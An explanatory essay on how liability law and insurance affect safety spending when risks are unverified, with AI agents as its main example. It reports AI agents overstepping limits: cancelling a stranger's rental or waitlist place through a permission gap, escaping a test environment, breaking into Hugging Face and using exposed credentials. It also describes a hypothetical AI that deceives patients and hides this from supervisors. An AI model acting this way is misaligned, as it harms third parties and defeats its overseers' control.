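# How Insurance and Liability Markets Shape Investment in Safety When Risks Are Unverified

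## Liability, insurance and unverified risk

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm done to others. Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer takes on part of that duty in return for a regular payment. The two are hard to separate in practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 per cent of all payments to victims of torts, the civil wrongs for which courts award compensation.

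Besides compensating victims, liability and insurance give companies a financial reason to prevent harm. A company that has to pay for the damage it causes will spend money to reduce it, and so will a company whose insurer charges more for dangerous conduct. But someone has to judge how dangerous the conduct is and whether a safety measure helps, and for a new technology the evidence may not exist. Artificial intelligence is in that position in 2026. Businesses are giving work to AI agents, programs that break a goal into steps and carry them out by operating other software, and insurers have few past losses from which to estimate what these agents will cost.

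### A cancelled storage unit

Suppose a removal firm uses an AI agent to book storage for its customers' furniture. A software vendor sold the firm the agent, which runs on a model from a large AI developer. One Friday, every storage unit in the city is full. The agent finds that one operator's booking system lets any user cancel any rental, so it cancels the rental of a family it has no connection with and takes the unit. The operator's staff see the cancellation and move the family's furniture into the yard, where rain ruins $60,000 worth of it.

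The case is invented, but a similar one happened in Australia. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list, without its user's approval, while trying to get the user into a class. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the agent could not reverse the removal because the gym's software checked a user's permission to make a booking or join a waiting list, but not to cancel.

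### Whom the family can sue

The family cannot sue the agent because it is not a legal person. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide to American law, lists the people and companies behind it: the developer of the model, the vendor that packaged it as an agent, the business that deployed it and the employee who set it to work. In this case, the storage operator also belongs on the list, since its software allowed the cancellation.

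The removal firm is the obvious defendant. If a human employee had done the damage, the firm might have escaped liability by showing that the employee had gone off on business of their own, because employers are generally not liable for that. Mallesons' *Agentic AI*, an Australian law firm's analysis, points out that software is neither an employee nor an agent in the legal sense, and advises businesses to assume that they will be liable for what their agents do. The one decision that both law firms cite is from 2024, when a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. Similarly, under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may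 still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else.

Whether the firm then has to pay depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The removal firm would be negligent if a reasonable firm would have made its agent ask a person before cancelling anything, and this firm did not. California's general rule, as summarized by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care or skill. According to Mallesons, courts judging whether a business took enough care with an agent are likely to look at the agent's safeguards and how much human oversight the business kept.

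An agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that its user often cannot foresee them, which makes negligence hard to apply. It predicts that negligence will become easier to apply as the dangers of agents become common knowledge. A removal firm that could plausibly claim surprise in 2024 will find that harder after the gym story.

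Strict liability makes the injurer pay for harm it caused, however careful it was. Under this rule, the agent's vendor would owe the family for their furniture even if it had tested the agent for a year and never seen it cancel a stranger's booking. The European Union is adopting strict liability for some AI claims. Its Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product and the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Manufacturers are liable regardless of fault, but only if the product was defective and the defect caused the harm. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

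American courts have gone less far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* predicts that courts hearing design-defect claims will ask whether a safer design was feasible, so even a product liability claim can depend on which precautions the developer could have taken. Scholars disagree about which liability rule suits AI agents. David Vladeck argued in 2014 that advanced AI upsets the usual legal assumptions so much that strict liability may be the only stable rule. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes reserving strict liability for cases in which the system was a mere tool. In other cases, courts would reconstruct how the human and the system divided the planning.

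The threat of liability can deter users from using a product carelessly when they know it is dangerous. An essay in Lawfare argues that users' responsibility should grow with their capacity to make an informed choice. On that view, a removal firm's office clerk would bear little of the blame, because the clerk probably doesn't know what the booking system permits.

Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers now has terms making the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term cannot bind the family, because they did not sign the contract. But it can stop the removal firm from claiming back from the developer the money it paid the family, which can leave the cost with the company that knows least about the model.

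### Which policy pays

Suppose the removal firm has bought liability insurance. The premium is the price of the policy, here $6,000 a year. The deductible is the part of each loss the policyholder pays first. With a deductible of $25,000, the firm pays that much of the family's $60,000 and the insurer pays the other $35,000. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the agent had caused $2 million of damage under a policy with a $500,000 limit, the firm would have had to pay most of it itself. An exclusion is wording that removes a kind of loss from cover. If the policy excludes harm arising from generative AI, as some insurers' policies now do, the firm may have to pay the family the whole $60,000.

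Businesses usually hold several policies, each written for a different kind of claim, and none of the common ones had AI agents in view.

General liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage, among other things. The family's claim would normally fall under it, since they have no relationship with the firm and their complaint is about ruined furniture.

Cyber insurance covers break-ins to computer systems and their consequences. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by a British disputes firm, distinguishes the victim's policy from that of the business running the agent. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether a person or a program was responsible, so the storage operator may be able to claim on its own policy. The removal firm's cyber policy will not automatically cover an intrusion into someone else's system.

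Professional liability insurance, also known as errors and omissions cover, pays for mistakes in the services a business provides, but generally requires a wrongful act by the policyholder. In Stewarts' view, proof that the agent misbehaved is unlikely to be enough unless the firm also failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to it. The developer may have a technology version of this policy, which could pay if the family sued over a negligently built agent. Directors and officers insurance protects the people who run a company, and would be relevant if the removal firm's shareholders accused its board of ignoring the danger.

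Which of these pays depends more on how the claimant's lawyers frame the claim than on the technology, as Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* explains. One lawsuit could treat the cancellation as property damage, and another could treat the same cancellation as a defective service. Intent may also be disputed, because many policies exclude harm that the policyholder caused on purpose, and the agent's cancellation looks deliberate. Stewarts argue that a policyholder should answer that intent is a state of a human mind and that nobody at the firm had it. Courts have not yet settled this question.

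The insurer's payout also depends on how the policy counts events. Suppose the agent cancels 40 rentals in an afternoon and each family loses $20,000, for a total of $800,000. If the policy treats the cancellations as one event, the firm pays one deductible of $25,000 and the insurer pays up to its $500,000 limit. If each cancellation is a separate event, every loss falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Disputes over how to count events are likely to be common, because an agent can repeat an error much faster than a clerk can.

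Insurance also changes behaviour in two ways that work against the insurer. Moral hazard is the fall in care that can follow when someone else bears the loss. Once the removal firm is insured, for example, it may stop having a clerk review the agent's cancellations. Deductibles exist partly to limit this, by leaving the policyholder to bear part of the loss. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to want insurance most when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. If every removal firm pays the same premium, the firms that let their agents do anything will be the most eager to buy, and careful firms may decide that the price is too high for their level of risk.

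### Three things that may be unverified

An insurer setting that premium, or a judge deciding what a careful firm would have done, may lack any of three pieces of knowledge. People often call all three gaps "uncertainty about AI risk", which obscures the differences between them.

One open question is whether the hazard exists at all. AI agents are known to overstep their instructions. In July 2026, as Stewarts recount, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many experts also think that the most advanced AI systems could soon cause a major catastrophe, but Trout acknowledges that there is little consensus on this.

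Another unknown is how likely the harm is and how large it would be. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that harms from AI are well documented, but insurers lack reliable data to predict them. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely deploy AI, like the removal firm, rarely appear. Even a long list of incidents would not show how often agents cause harm without a count of the tasks they completed harmlessly. The size of a harm can be easier to establish than its likelihood. For example, insurers already know roughly what a copyright lawsuit costs, whether or not an AI system prompted it.

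Estimates of a risk can differ widely even when nobody doubts the hazard. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, compares two estimates of the frequency of serious incidents from the earlier decades of commercial nuclear power. Insurers estimated about one per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while the latest government report at the time gave one per 20,000, a fiftyfold difference. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means an incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every two centuries by the government's. The insurers' figure turned out to be of the right order of magnitude.

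The last question is whether a precaution reduces the harm. The gym case was a small accidental experiment. The agent got through where the booking software lacked a permission check, but a check stopped it when it tried to restore the stranger's place. This is decent evidence that a permission check blocks this kind of interference, although nobody knows how often agents attempt it. The evidence covers only one route, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents got past access controls elsewhere by using exposed credentials they had found.

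Conversely, a risk is sometimes well verified when the precaution against it is not. A removal firm might know from its records that its agent gets one booking in 500 wrong and what each mistake costs, then pay for a monitoring tool whose effect nobody has measured.

### When safety spending pays its owner

Suppose the removal firm considers having a clerk approve every cancellation, which would cost $4,000 a year in staff time. This may well protect strangers, but the firm will generally get its money back only if two conditions hold.

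The first is that courts, insurers and customers recognise the risk, meaning they accept it as real and can trace it to the company that creates it. If a court thinks no sensible manager would have expected an agent to cancel a stranger's rental, the firm owes nothing under negligence with or without the clerk, so the $4,000 saves it nothing. Tracing can also fail, because the family may never learn that an agent was involved, and the firm or its vendor may hold the only logs. *Acting with AI* argues that courts should not treat missing evidence as neutral when the developer or the deploying business controlled the record-keeping.

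The second condition is that someone has shown that the precaution works, with strong enough evidence that others will pay for it. An insurer that cannot tell whether the clerk catches bad cancellations will charge the firm the same as a competitor without a clerk, and customers have no reason to pay the firm more either.

A partial exception is a company that is strictly liable and bears its own losses. It gains from a precaution that works, even if nobody else is convinced, because it pays fewer claims. It still has to believe in the precaution enough to buy it, and with a harm that might strike once in thirty years, it will learn very little from its own experience. If it has insurance at a flat premium, most of the saving goes to the insurer.

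Insurers therefore strongly influence both conditions, and some scholars hope that they will do part of a regulator's work. An insurer loses money when its customer does harm, so it has a motive to inspect the agent before selling cover, to insist on the clerk, and to charge careless firms more. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, makes this argument but concedes a serious weakness. A liability insurer loses money only on harm for which its customer has to pay, and hiring lawyers sometimes reduces those losses more cheaply than improving safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, because the findings might have served as evidence of negligence. This reduced the company's legal exposure, but it also meant that the company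 learned less about how to prevent another attack.

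## What a company gains by preventing harm

A company deciding whether to buy a precaution compares the price with the losses it expects to avoid. Those losses are often much smaller than the harm the precaution would prevent, and economists measure the gap with a simple model of accidents.

Suppose a company spends x dollars a year on care. An accident that does harm H occurs with yearly probability p(x), which falls as spending rises. One more dollar of care changes the probability by p′(x), a negative number, so on average it saves society −p′(x)·H. Ideally the company would keep spending until the last dollar prevented only a dollar of expected harm.

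An uninsured company saves less by preventing an accident than society does. It pays only if others recognise the harm and charge it to the company, which happens with probability q, and it cannot pay more than its assets, A. One more dollar of care therefore saves the company −p′(x)·q·min(H, A), where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm, H, and the company's assets.

A company whose insurance covers the whole harm bears none of the loss itself, so it gains from preventing harm only through a lower premium. If v is the share of the risk reduction that the premium reflects, another dollar of care saves the company −p′(x)·q·v·H. The value of v is near 1 when the insurer inspects closely and bases the premium on what it finds, and zero when the premium is flat.

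### One precaution, several companies

Suppose a precaution costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It reduces expected losses by $50 million a year (0.5 per cent of $10 billion), so society's net gain is $30 million a year.

An uninsured company with $2 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, and half a per cent of $2 billion is $10 million. Even if everyone would blame it for the accident, the company won't spend $20 million to save $10 million. With full insurance, it saves $50 million times q times v, so the precaution pays only if q times v is at least 0.4.

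| Company | q | v | Yearly saving | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, $2 billion in assets | 1 | – | $10 million | No |
| Uninsured, $6 billion in assets | 1 | – | $30 million | Yes |
| Uninsured, $6 billion in assets | 0.5 | – | $15 million | No |
| Fully insured | 1 | 0.5 | $25 million | Yes |
| Fully insured | 0.6 | 0.6 | $18 million | No |
| Fully insured | 1 | 0 | Nothing | No |

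Moderate doubts can together make a precaution unprofitable. In the fifth row, the precaution loses money even though the company will probably be held liable for the accident and its insurer credits most of the improvement. The value of q is low for harms that nobody has yet recognised, and v is low when nobody can prove that the precaution works.

A low q and a low A need different remedies, though economists have often treated them as the same problem. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, proposes separating injurers who escape a lawsuit from injurers who cannot pay. Making a company hold more money does nothing about harm that nobody traces to it. Insurance does not solve that problem either. If q is zero, the company has no liability to insure, however well an insurer could have priced it. The legal scholars Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on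 the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs.

The formulas also show that insurance strengthens the incentive to take care only if v is greater than A divided by H. For the $2 billion company that threshold is 0.2, so even an insurer with a rough idea of the precaution's value would strengthen its incentive. A company that could pay the whole $10 billion itself already has the full incentive, and insurance can only weaken it.

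But the poorer company has little reason to buy the insurance. Before the company takes the precaution, a premium that matched the risk would be about $100 million a year (1 per cent of $10 billion). Without insurance, it expects to lose only $20 million a year, because other people would bear most of the harm. This is one argument for making such insurance compulsory.

### Companies that cannot pay

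An injurer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled people and companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Under strict liability they take too little care, because they cannot lose more than they own.

Weil argues in Noema that an AI developer already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. If a company is worth $2 billion, its owners lose the same amount whether an accident costs other people $3 billion or $30 billion. They would gain nothing from a containment system that reduced the larger accident to the smaller one, even though it would prevent $27 billion in harm.

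A negligence rule can give a company more reason to take precautions than strict liability does here, because a careful company owes nothing. In the example, the $2 billion company can pay $20 million for the precaution and be free of liability, or skip it and face a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, which also costs $20 million on average. A company with slightly more than $2 billion in assets would therefore take the precaution, whereas under strict liability it would need more than $4 billion. But negligence has this effect only if the court knows about the precaution and considers it part of reasonable care.

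Judgment-proof companies also engage in too many dangerous activities, as Shavell (2005) showed in a later model. Suppose the $2 billion company's product earns $60 million a year and carries the 1 per cent risk of a $10 billion accident. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so society would be better off without the product, but the company sells it because its own expected loss is only $20 million a year.

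An exception arises because a company cannot lose in an accident what it has already spent on care, which makes care slightly cheaper for a company that would lose everything in one. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) finds that this can lead to excessive care, but never when precautions reduce only the size of the harm. The effect is tiny for rare disasters. With a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident, it lowers the effective cost of the $20 million precaution by $100,000.

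A more important complication is that bankruptcy costs the owners their future profits as well as their current assets. Trout takes this point from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. If the $2 billion company expects future profits worth $3 billion today, it has $5 billion at stake. The precaution then saves it $25 million a year, so it buys the precaution. If the company has only a 40 per cent chance of surviving long enough to earn those profits, its stake falls to $3.2 billion and its saving to $16 million, so it doesn't buy. A start-up running out of cash may sensibly worry more about next year's funding than about a rare disaster.

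Some companies limit the assets they could lose in a lawsuit. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that large companies tended to leave hazardous production to small firms with few assets. Some New York taxi owners borrowed against their medallions, the licences that were their main asset, even after courts had found them liable for crashes. This left less for the victims to collect.

Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. Trout considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks one company could insure commercially. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed more money from their investors just after a disaster. Those figures are now old, and $20 billion is a smaller threat to the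 developers that have grown most since then.

No company is rich enough to pay for the worst disasters. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use an AI system to spread a worse virus. It proposes that the leading AI companies share liability for whatever the responsible company cannot pay. Suppose five companies have $2 billion each, and one of them could cause the $10 billion accident. The precaution still saves that company $10 million, because it would lose the same $2 billion as before. But the precaution now saves each of the other four $10 million too, so together they have a strong reason to monitor the company, or even to help pay for the precaution.

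### Contracts that cap the vendor's liability

A contract can limit a company's losses to far less than would bankrupt it. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the removal firm from the earlier example pays $3,000 a year for its AI agent, then under such a cap it can recover at most $3,000 from the vendor toward the $60,000 it owes the family for their ruined furniture.

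The cap weakens the incentive of the company best placed to fix the fault. Suppose 10,000 removal firms use the same agent, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a $60,000 accident. That makes 100 accidents a year, costing $6 million. A better permission check would cost the vendor $1 million a year and could halve the number of accidents, preventing $3 million of harm. But if the families claim from the removal firms, the vendor saves at most $3,000 on each of the 50 accidents prevented, or $150,000 a year.

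In principle, the removal firms could solve this by paying more for a safer agent. The check would save each of them $300 a year on average, and an extra $100 a year from every customer would cover its cost. Economists have long argued that companies can undo a legal division of liability through the prices in their contracts. But this works only if the removal firms can tell that the agent is safer and expect to pay for accidents themselves. A firm that would go bankrupt after a single serious claim has less reason to pay extra.

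### How competition divides the spending

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models what happens when companies share the gains from safety through prices. One developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In Tsoy's example, these are travel agencies, and their chatbots may damage the agencies' reputations by giving customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

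The developer first chooses how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. Each agency decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the developer's safety investment and k is the agency's. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, and b sets how much imperfect training adds to it. A higher β means that training reduces the extra cost faster. The last parameter, ρ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's training carries over to the agency's work.

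Each agency tops up the developer's training to a target level. If the target is 100 units and the developer provides 60, the agency adds 40. If the developer provides 80, the agency adds 20, and the chatbot is no safer than before. The developer improves safety only if it provides more than 100 units.

Competition makes agencies aim for more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, and part of its gain is therefore profit that they lose. With five agencies selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), an agency gains 2.3 times as much from cutting its own costs as the industry does. If β is 1, each agency aims for about 50 per cent more safety than would maximise total profit.

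That isn't necessarily too much safety for the public. With the same numbers, the agencies still invest less than would maximise the total of their profits and their customers' benefits. Tsoy's main measure of those benefits also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. More rivals do not always mean more safety, because each agency then sells less and gains less from lowering its cost per sale.

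The developer pays for all its safety training but has to share the benefit. Suppose the developer and the agencies have equal bargaining power, the agencies pay by subscription, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the agencies still add training of their own, the developer invests only about a quarter of what would maximise the industry's profit. Each agency then makes up the shortfall by paying for training that the developer could have done once for all of them. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the developer to do more, but each negotiates its fee alone.

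Tsoy also considers a law that moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer. The developer raises its fees to match, and safety investment does not change. This result is a reason to doubt that vendors' liability caps matter much for routine errors, at least where customers understand the risk and can pay for it.

But the model leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers errors that happen often enough for more training data to reduce them predictably, and it assumes that the travel agencies bear the resulting costs. An agency soon learns that its chatbot misleads customers, and the customers know whom to blame. A company is unlikely to learn the same way about a disaster that has never happened, and the victims, mostly people who had never used its product, are unlikely to know whom to blame.

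### Research that rivals can use

Trout concludes that competition distorts AI developers' safety spending at least as much as their limited assets do. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident. That doubt is a guess about two people's motives, but the economics of research also supports his conclusion.

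Safety research usually costs the same no matter how many products it protects. Suppose a $30 million project would prevent $50 million of liability across the AI industry. A company with the whole market would fund it. If five companies split the market equally, each would save only $10 million, so none would fund it alone.

The problem gets worse if the results leak to rivals, an effect economists call a spillover. Algorithms are easier to copy than factories, and researchers can take what they know to a new employer. California, where many of them work, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If one of the five companies paid for the project, the other four might each save $10 million without contributing, so every company has a reason to wait for another to pay.

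Trout expects the shortage to be worst for exploratory research. Developers have put a lot of work into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it a better product. They have less reason to look for new ways of building AI that engineers could mathematically prove is safe.

Reputation has a similar weakness as an incentive. Trout warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, could damage every AI developer. The company that caused the accident would bear only part of that damage, so it has too little reason to prevent one.

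Competition for customers can add to the cost of a precaution. Suppose the $20 million precaution also delays a new model by a month, and the developer loses $100 million of profit to a rival in that time. The precaution now costs the developer $120 million, more than the $50 million it could save even if q and v were both 1. The cost to society is much lower, because most of the lost profit goes to the rival. Making the developer pay for every accident would not close this gap, but a rule that delayed both companies might, because neither would lose customers to the other.

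Competition rewards some kinds of safety. Customers notice made-up facts in a model's output, so a developer that fixes this gains sales as well as avoiding claims. They are much less likely to notice a lower chance of a catastrophe. Trout argues that developers neglect such risks, citing reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The reports show that some developers put speed first, but the survey is weaker evidence that spending was too low because it records only researchers' opinions.

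Businesses that deploy AI face the same pressure. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking takes human time. A removal firm that has a clerk approve every cancellation pays for the clerk, while a rival that skips this check saves the money and leaves strangers to bear the risk. In their model, deploying unchecked AI can therefore be profitable for each firm even as the hidden risk to everyone grows. They suggest that early AI products succeeded partly because people could check a chat reply or an image in seconds, and that the work of agents that do long tasks will be harder to check.

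### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would be impossible. He proposes that courts make AI companies pay for that risk earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. The company would compensate the victims for their injuries and also pay punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster.

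In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 patients, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the 100 patients as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of $100,000 in compensation.

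Not every injury reveals the same danger, so Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensation and CT is the total expected compensation, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the larger risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of disaster, EP is 1, and if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of EP across all the injuries. A patient whom the system deceived might therefore receive five times as much as a patient equally injured by an ordinary software fault.

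One of Trout's four objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) is that Weil's proposal would require a major change to American tort law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Weil acknowledges that courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and that they are reluctant to award many times the plaintiff's actual loss (200 times, in his example). He replies that state courts or legislatures could change the doctrine. This deals with the requirement of malice or recklessness, but a legislature cannot override the Constitution, so the size of the awards remains a serious obstacle.

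Trout also doubts that there will be enough smaller accidents closely tied to the large risks. Weil concedes that the proposal works badly if such accidents are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to think they are. This matters because the clinical trial example treats the smaller accident as certain. If it had only a one in ten chance, an award of $2 billion would cost the developer $200 million on average. To make the developer face the full risk, the court would have to award $20 billion, which the developer might be unable to pay.

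A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a disaster less likely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says it is why his formula gives so much weight to the link between the injury and the larger risk. His answer is sound in principle, but it requires a jury to estimate that link as well.

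Trout also objects that the risks are hard to estimate. He expects courts' estimates to vary widely and to overlook much of the available information. If one jury put the chance of disaster at 0.2 per cent and another at 0.02 per cent, the same conduct would cost $2 billion or $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, usually before anything has gone wrong. He suggests that juries rely on experts who test whether a system could cause a particular disaster and whether it would try.

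It is less clear how much a jury gains from judging the risk after an accident. Weil argues that an accident reveals new information about the system's dangers. But his formula measures the risk that a reasonable company would have seen when it deployed the system, so he says experts should not raise their estimates because the accident happened. They may use the accident only to decide which dangers to examine.

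Trout's remaining objection is that such an indirect and unpredictable penalty may not make developers more careful, because spending on good lawyers might bring a more reliable return than spending on safety. If a developer faces a possible $2 billion award, a $20 million legal team pays for itself by lowering the chance of losing by one percentage point. Weil's best answer is to have legislatures set the rules in advance and require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous. Insurers would then charge for the risk from the day of deployment, long before any trial. He was still advocating this combination in a February talk at Harvard College (2026). The combination would give developers an earlier and steadier reason to take care if insurers could tell which precautions reduced the risk.

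## Harms that nobody has yet recognised

A company can create a serious risk for decades without paying anything for it. The harm may appear long after the sale, when the company has closed or changed hands. Victims may be unable to tell which product hurt them, especially if their illness has many other causes. A court applying negligence may decide that nobody could have foreseen the danger when the company sold the product. In all these situations, q (the chance that others recognise the harm and charge it to the company) is close to zero.

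The company has some control over that chance, because it is often better placed than anyone else to study its own product. The liability rule partly determines whether it has a reason to do so.

### When testing pays

Suppose a manufacturer has developed a new glue. There is a 10 per cent chance that the fumes cause lung disease, and if they do, the harm will total $100 million. A $1 million test would show whether they do, and the manufacturer could make a dangerous glue harmless by spending $20 million to change the formula.

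Without the test, changing the glue's formula isn't worthwhile, because it costs $20 million and prevents an expected $10 million of harm. With the test, the manufacturer changes the formula only if the glue is dangerous, which costs $2 million on average. Including $1 million for the test, the manufacturer spends an average of $3 million to prevent the same expected harm.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyses when liability leads a company to investigate a danger like this. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises and extends Shavell's results. Strict liability gives an uninsured company the right incentive. The glue manufacturer has to pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it compares $3 million with $10 million and runs the test.

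Under negligence, the result depends on what the court counts as reasonable care. If the court treats the failure to test as negligent in itself, the untested manufacturer again expects to pay $10 million, so it tests. But a court might judge the manufacturer only on what it knew. In that case, a manufacturer that never tested the glue had no good reason to change the formula, so it took reasonable care and owes nothing. It therefore saves $3 million on average by not testing.

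This version of negligence can still give manufacturers a reason to test. If the glue had a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, a reasonable manufacturer would change the formula even without a test, at a cost of $20 million. The test would let it skip this expense half the time, reducing its average cost to $11 million, including the test. So the rule encourages tests of products that already seem dangerous and discourages tests of products that most people presume to be safe.

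Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in 1992 that a negligence rule can also encourage too much research, because a careful company owes nothing for the harm that its care fails to prevent. Suppose the test costs $5 million and the new formula prevents only half the harm. With the 10 per cent risk, testing costs society $12 million on average, including the remaining harm, compared with $10 million if nobody tests. But if the court requires testing, a manufacturer that tests pays only $7 million on average, so it will choose to test.

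Insurance adds another reason not to test. A manufacturer that hasn't tested its glue can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. Testing will probably save it money, but might reveal a danger that requires a new formula costing $20 million. If the average saving from testing is small, a cautious company may prefer the certain premium. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a better insurance policy can remove this risk under strict liability. In the example, the insurer could charge $2 million to every manufacturer that tests and pay for the new formula whenever the test finds a danger. Their model assumes that insurers can tell which companies have tested. Trout treats companies as generally indifferent to this kind of gamble, so the risk probably matters most to small firms.

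### Choosing not to know

These models also assume that courts can find out what caused the harm. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner 1997) argues that courts often can't do this for toxic products unless the manufacturer has done the research. American courts require victims to produce scientific evidence that the product caused their illness, and if the manufacturer never looks for that evidence, probably nobody else will.

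Even under strict liability, a manufacturer may save money by not testing. Suppose that without a test, the glue's victims have only a 20 per cent chance of proving what made them ill. The manufacturer's expected liability then falls from $10 million to $2 million, which is less than the cost of testing.

| Liability rule | Average cost without the test | Average cost with the test |
|---|---|---|
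| Strict liability | $10 million | $3 million |
| Negligence, if the court requires testing | $10 million | $3 million |
| Negligence, judged on what the company knew | Nothing | $3 million |
| Strict liability, if victims have a 20 per cent chance of proving the cause | $2 million | $3 million |

Manufacturers have even less reason to test a product that has been on sale for years. A new formula cannot undo past sales, and the test might give victims proof. If the glue is dangerous, past sales would cause $50 million of harm, and a bad test result would raise the manufacturer's chance of having to pay for it from 20 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Before the manufacturer knows the result, this adds about $4 million to the expected cost of testing.

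Wagner separates ignorance that a company could prevent from ignorance that science cannot remove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers might need six million rodents. But one or two laboratory tests can give a first indication of whether a chemical is dangerous, and in the mid-1990s a full set of cancer tests cost $2 million to $4 million.

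Many manufacturers had not done even basic tests. In 1984 the US National Research Council estimated that no toxicity information existed for about 80 per cent of 48,523 chemicals in commercial use. Manufacturers had tested the chemicals they produced in large quantities no more often than the others. The share with no toxicity information was much lower for pesticides (38 per cent) and drugs (25 per cent), which generally needed testing and government approval before they went on sale.

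The comparison suggests that compulsory testing works, but it is weaker evidence that liability discourages testing, because manufacturers may avoid testing for several other reasons that Wagner gives. Customers tend to assume that products are safe, so a tested chemical sells no better than an untested one. Rivals can use published results for free. Managers may have moved to another job by the time anyone falls ill.

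Her argument applies less to injuries that appear immediately, or to rare diseases that doctors can link to one substance, because victims can prove the cause without the manufacturer's help. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) describes companies that actively maintained ignorance and delayed liability by controlling the research on their products, particularly in biomedicine.

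### Risks that science could not reveal

Courts have to distinguish a manufacturer that refused to look for a danger from one that could not have found it. The state-of-the-art defence, or development-risks defence, protects a company if the science of the day could not have revealed the danger.

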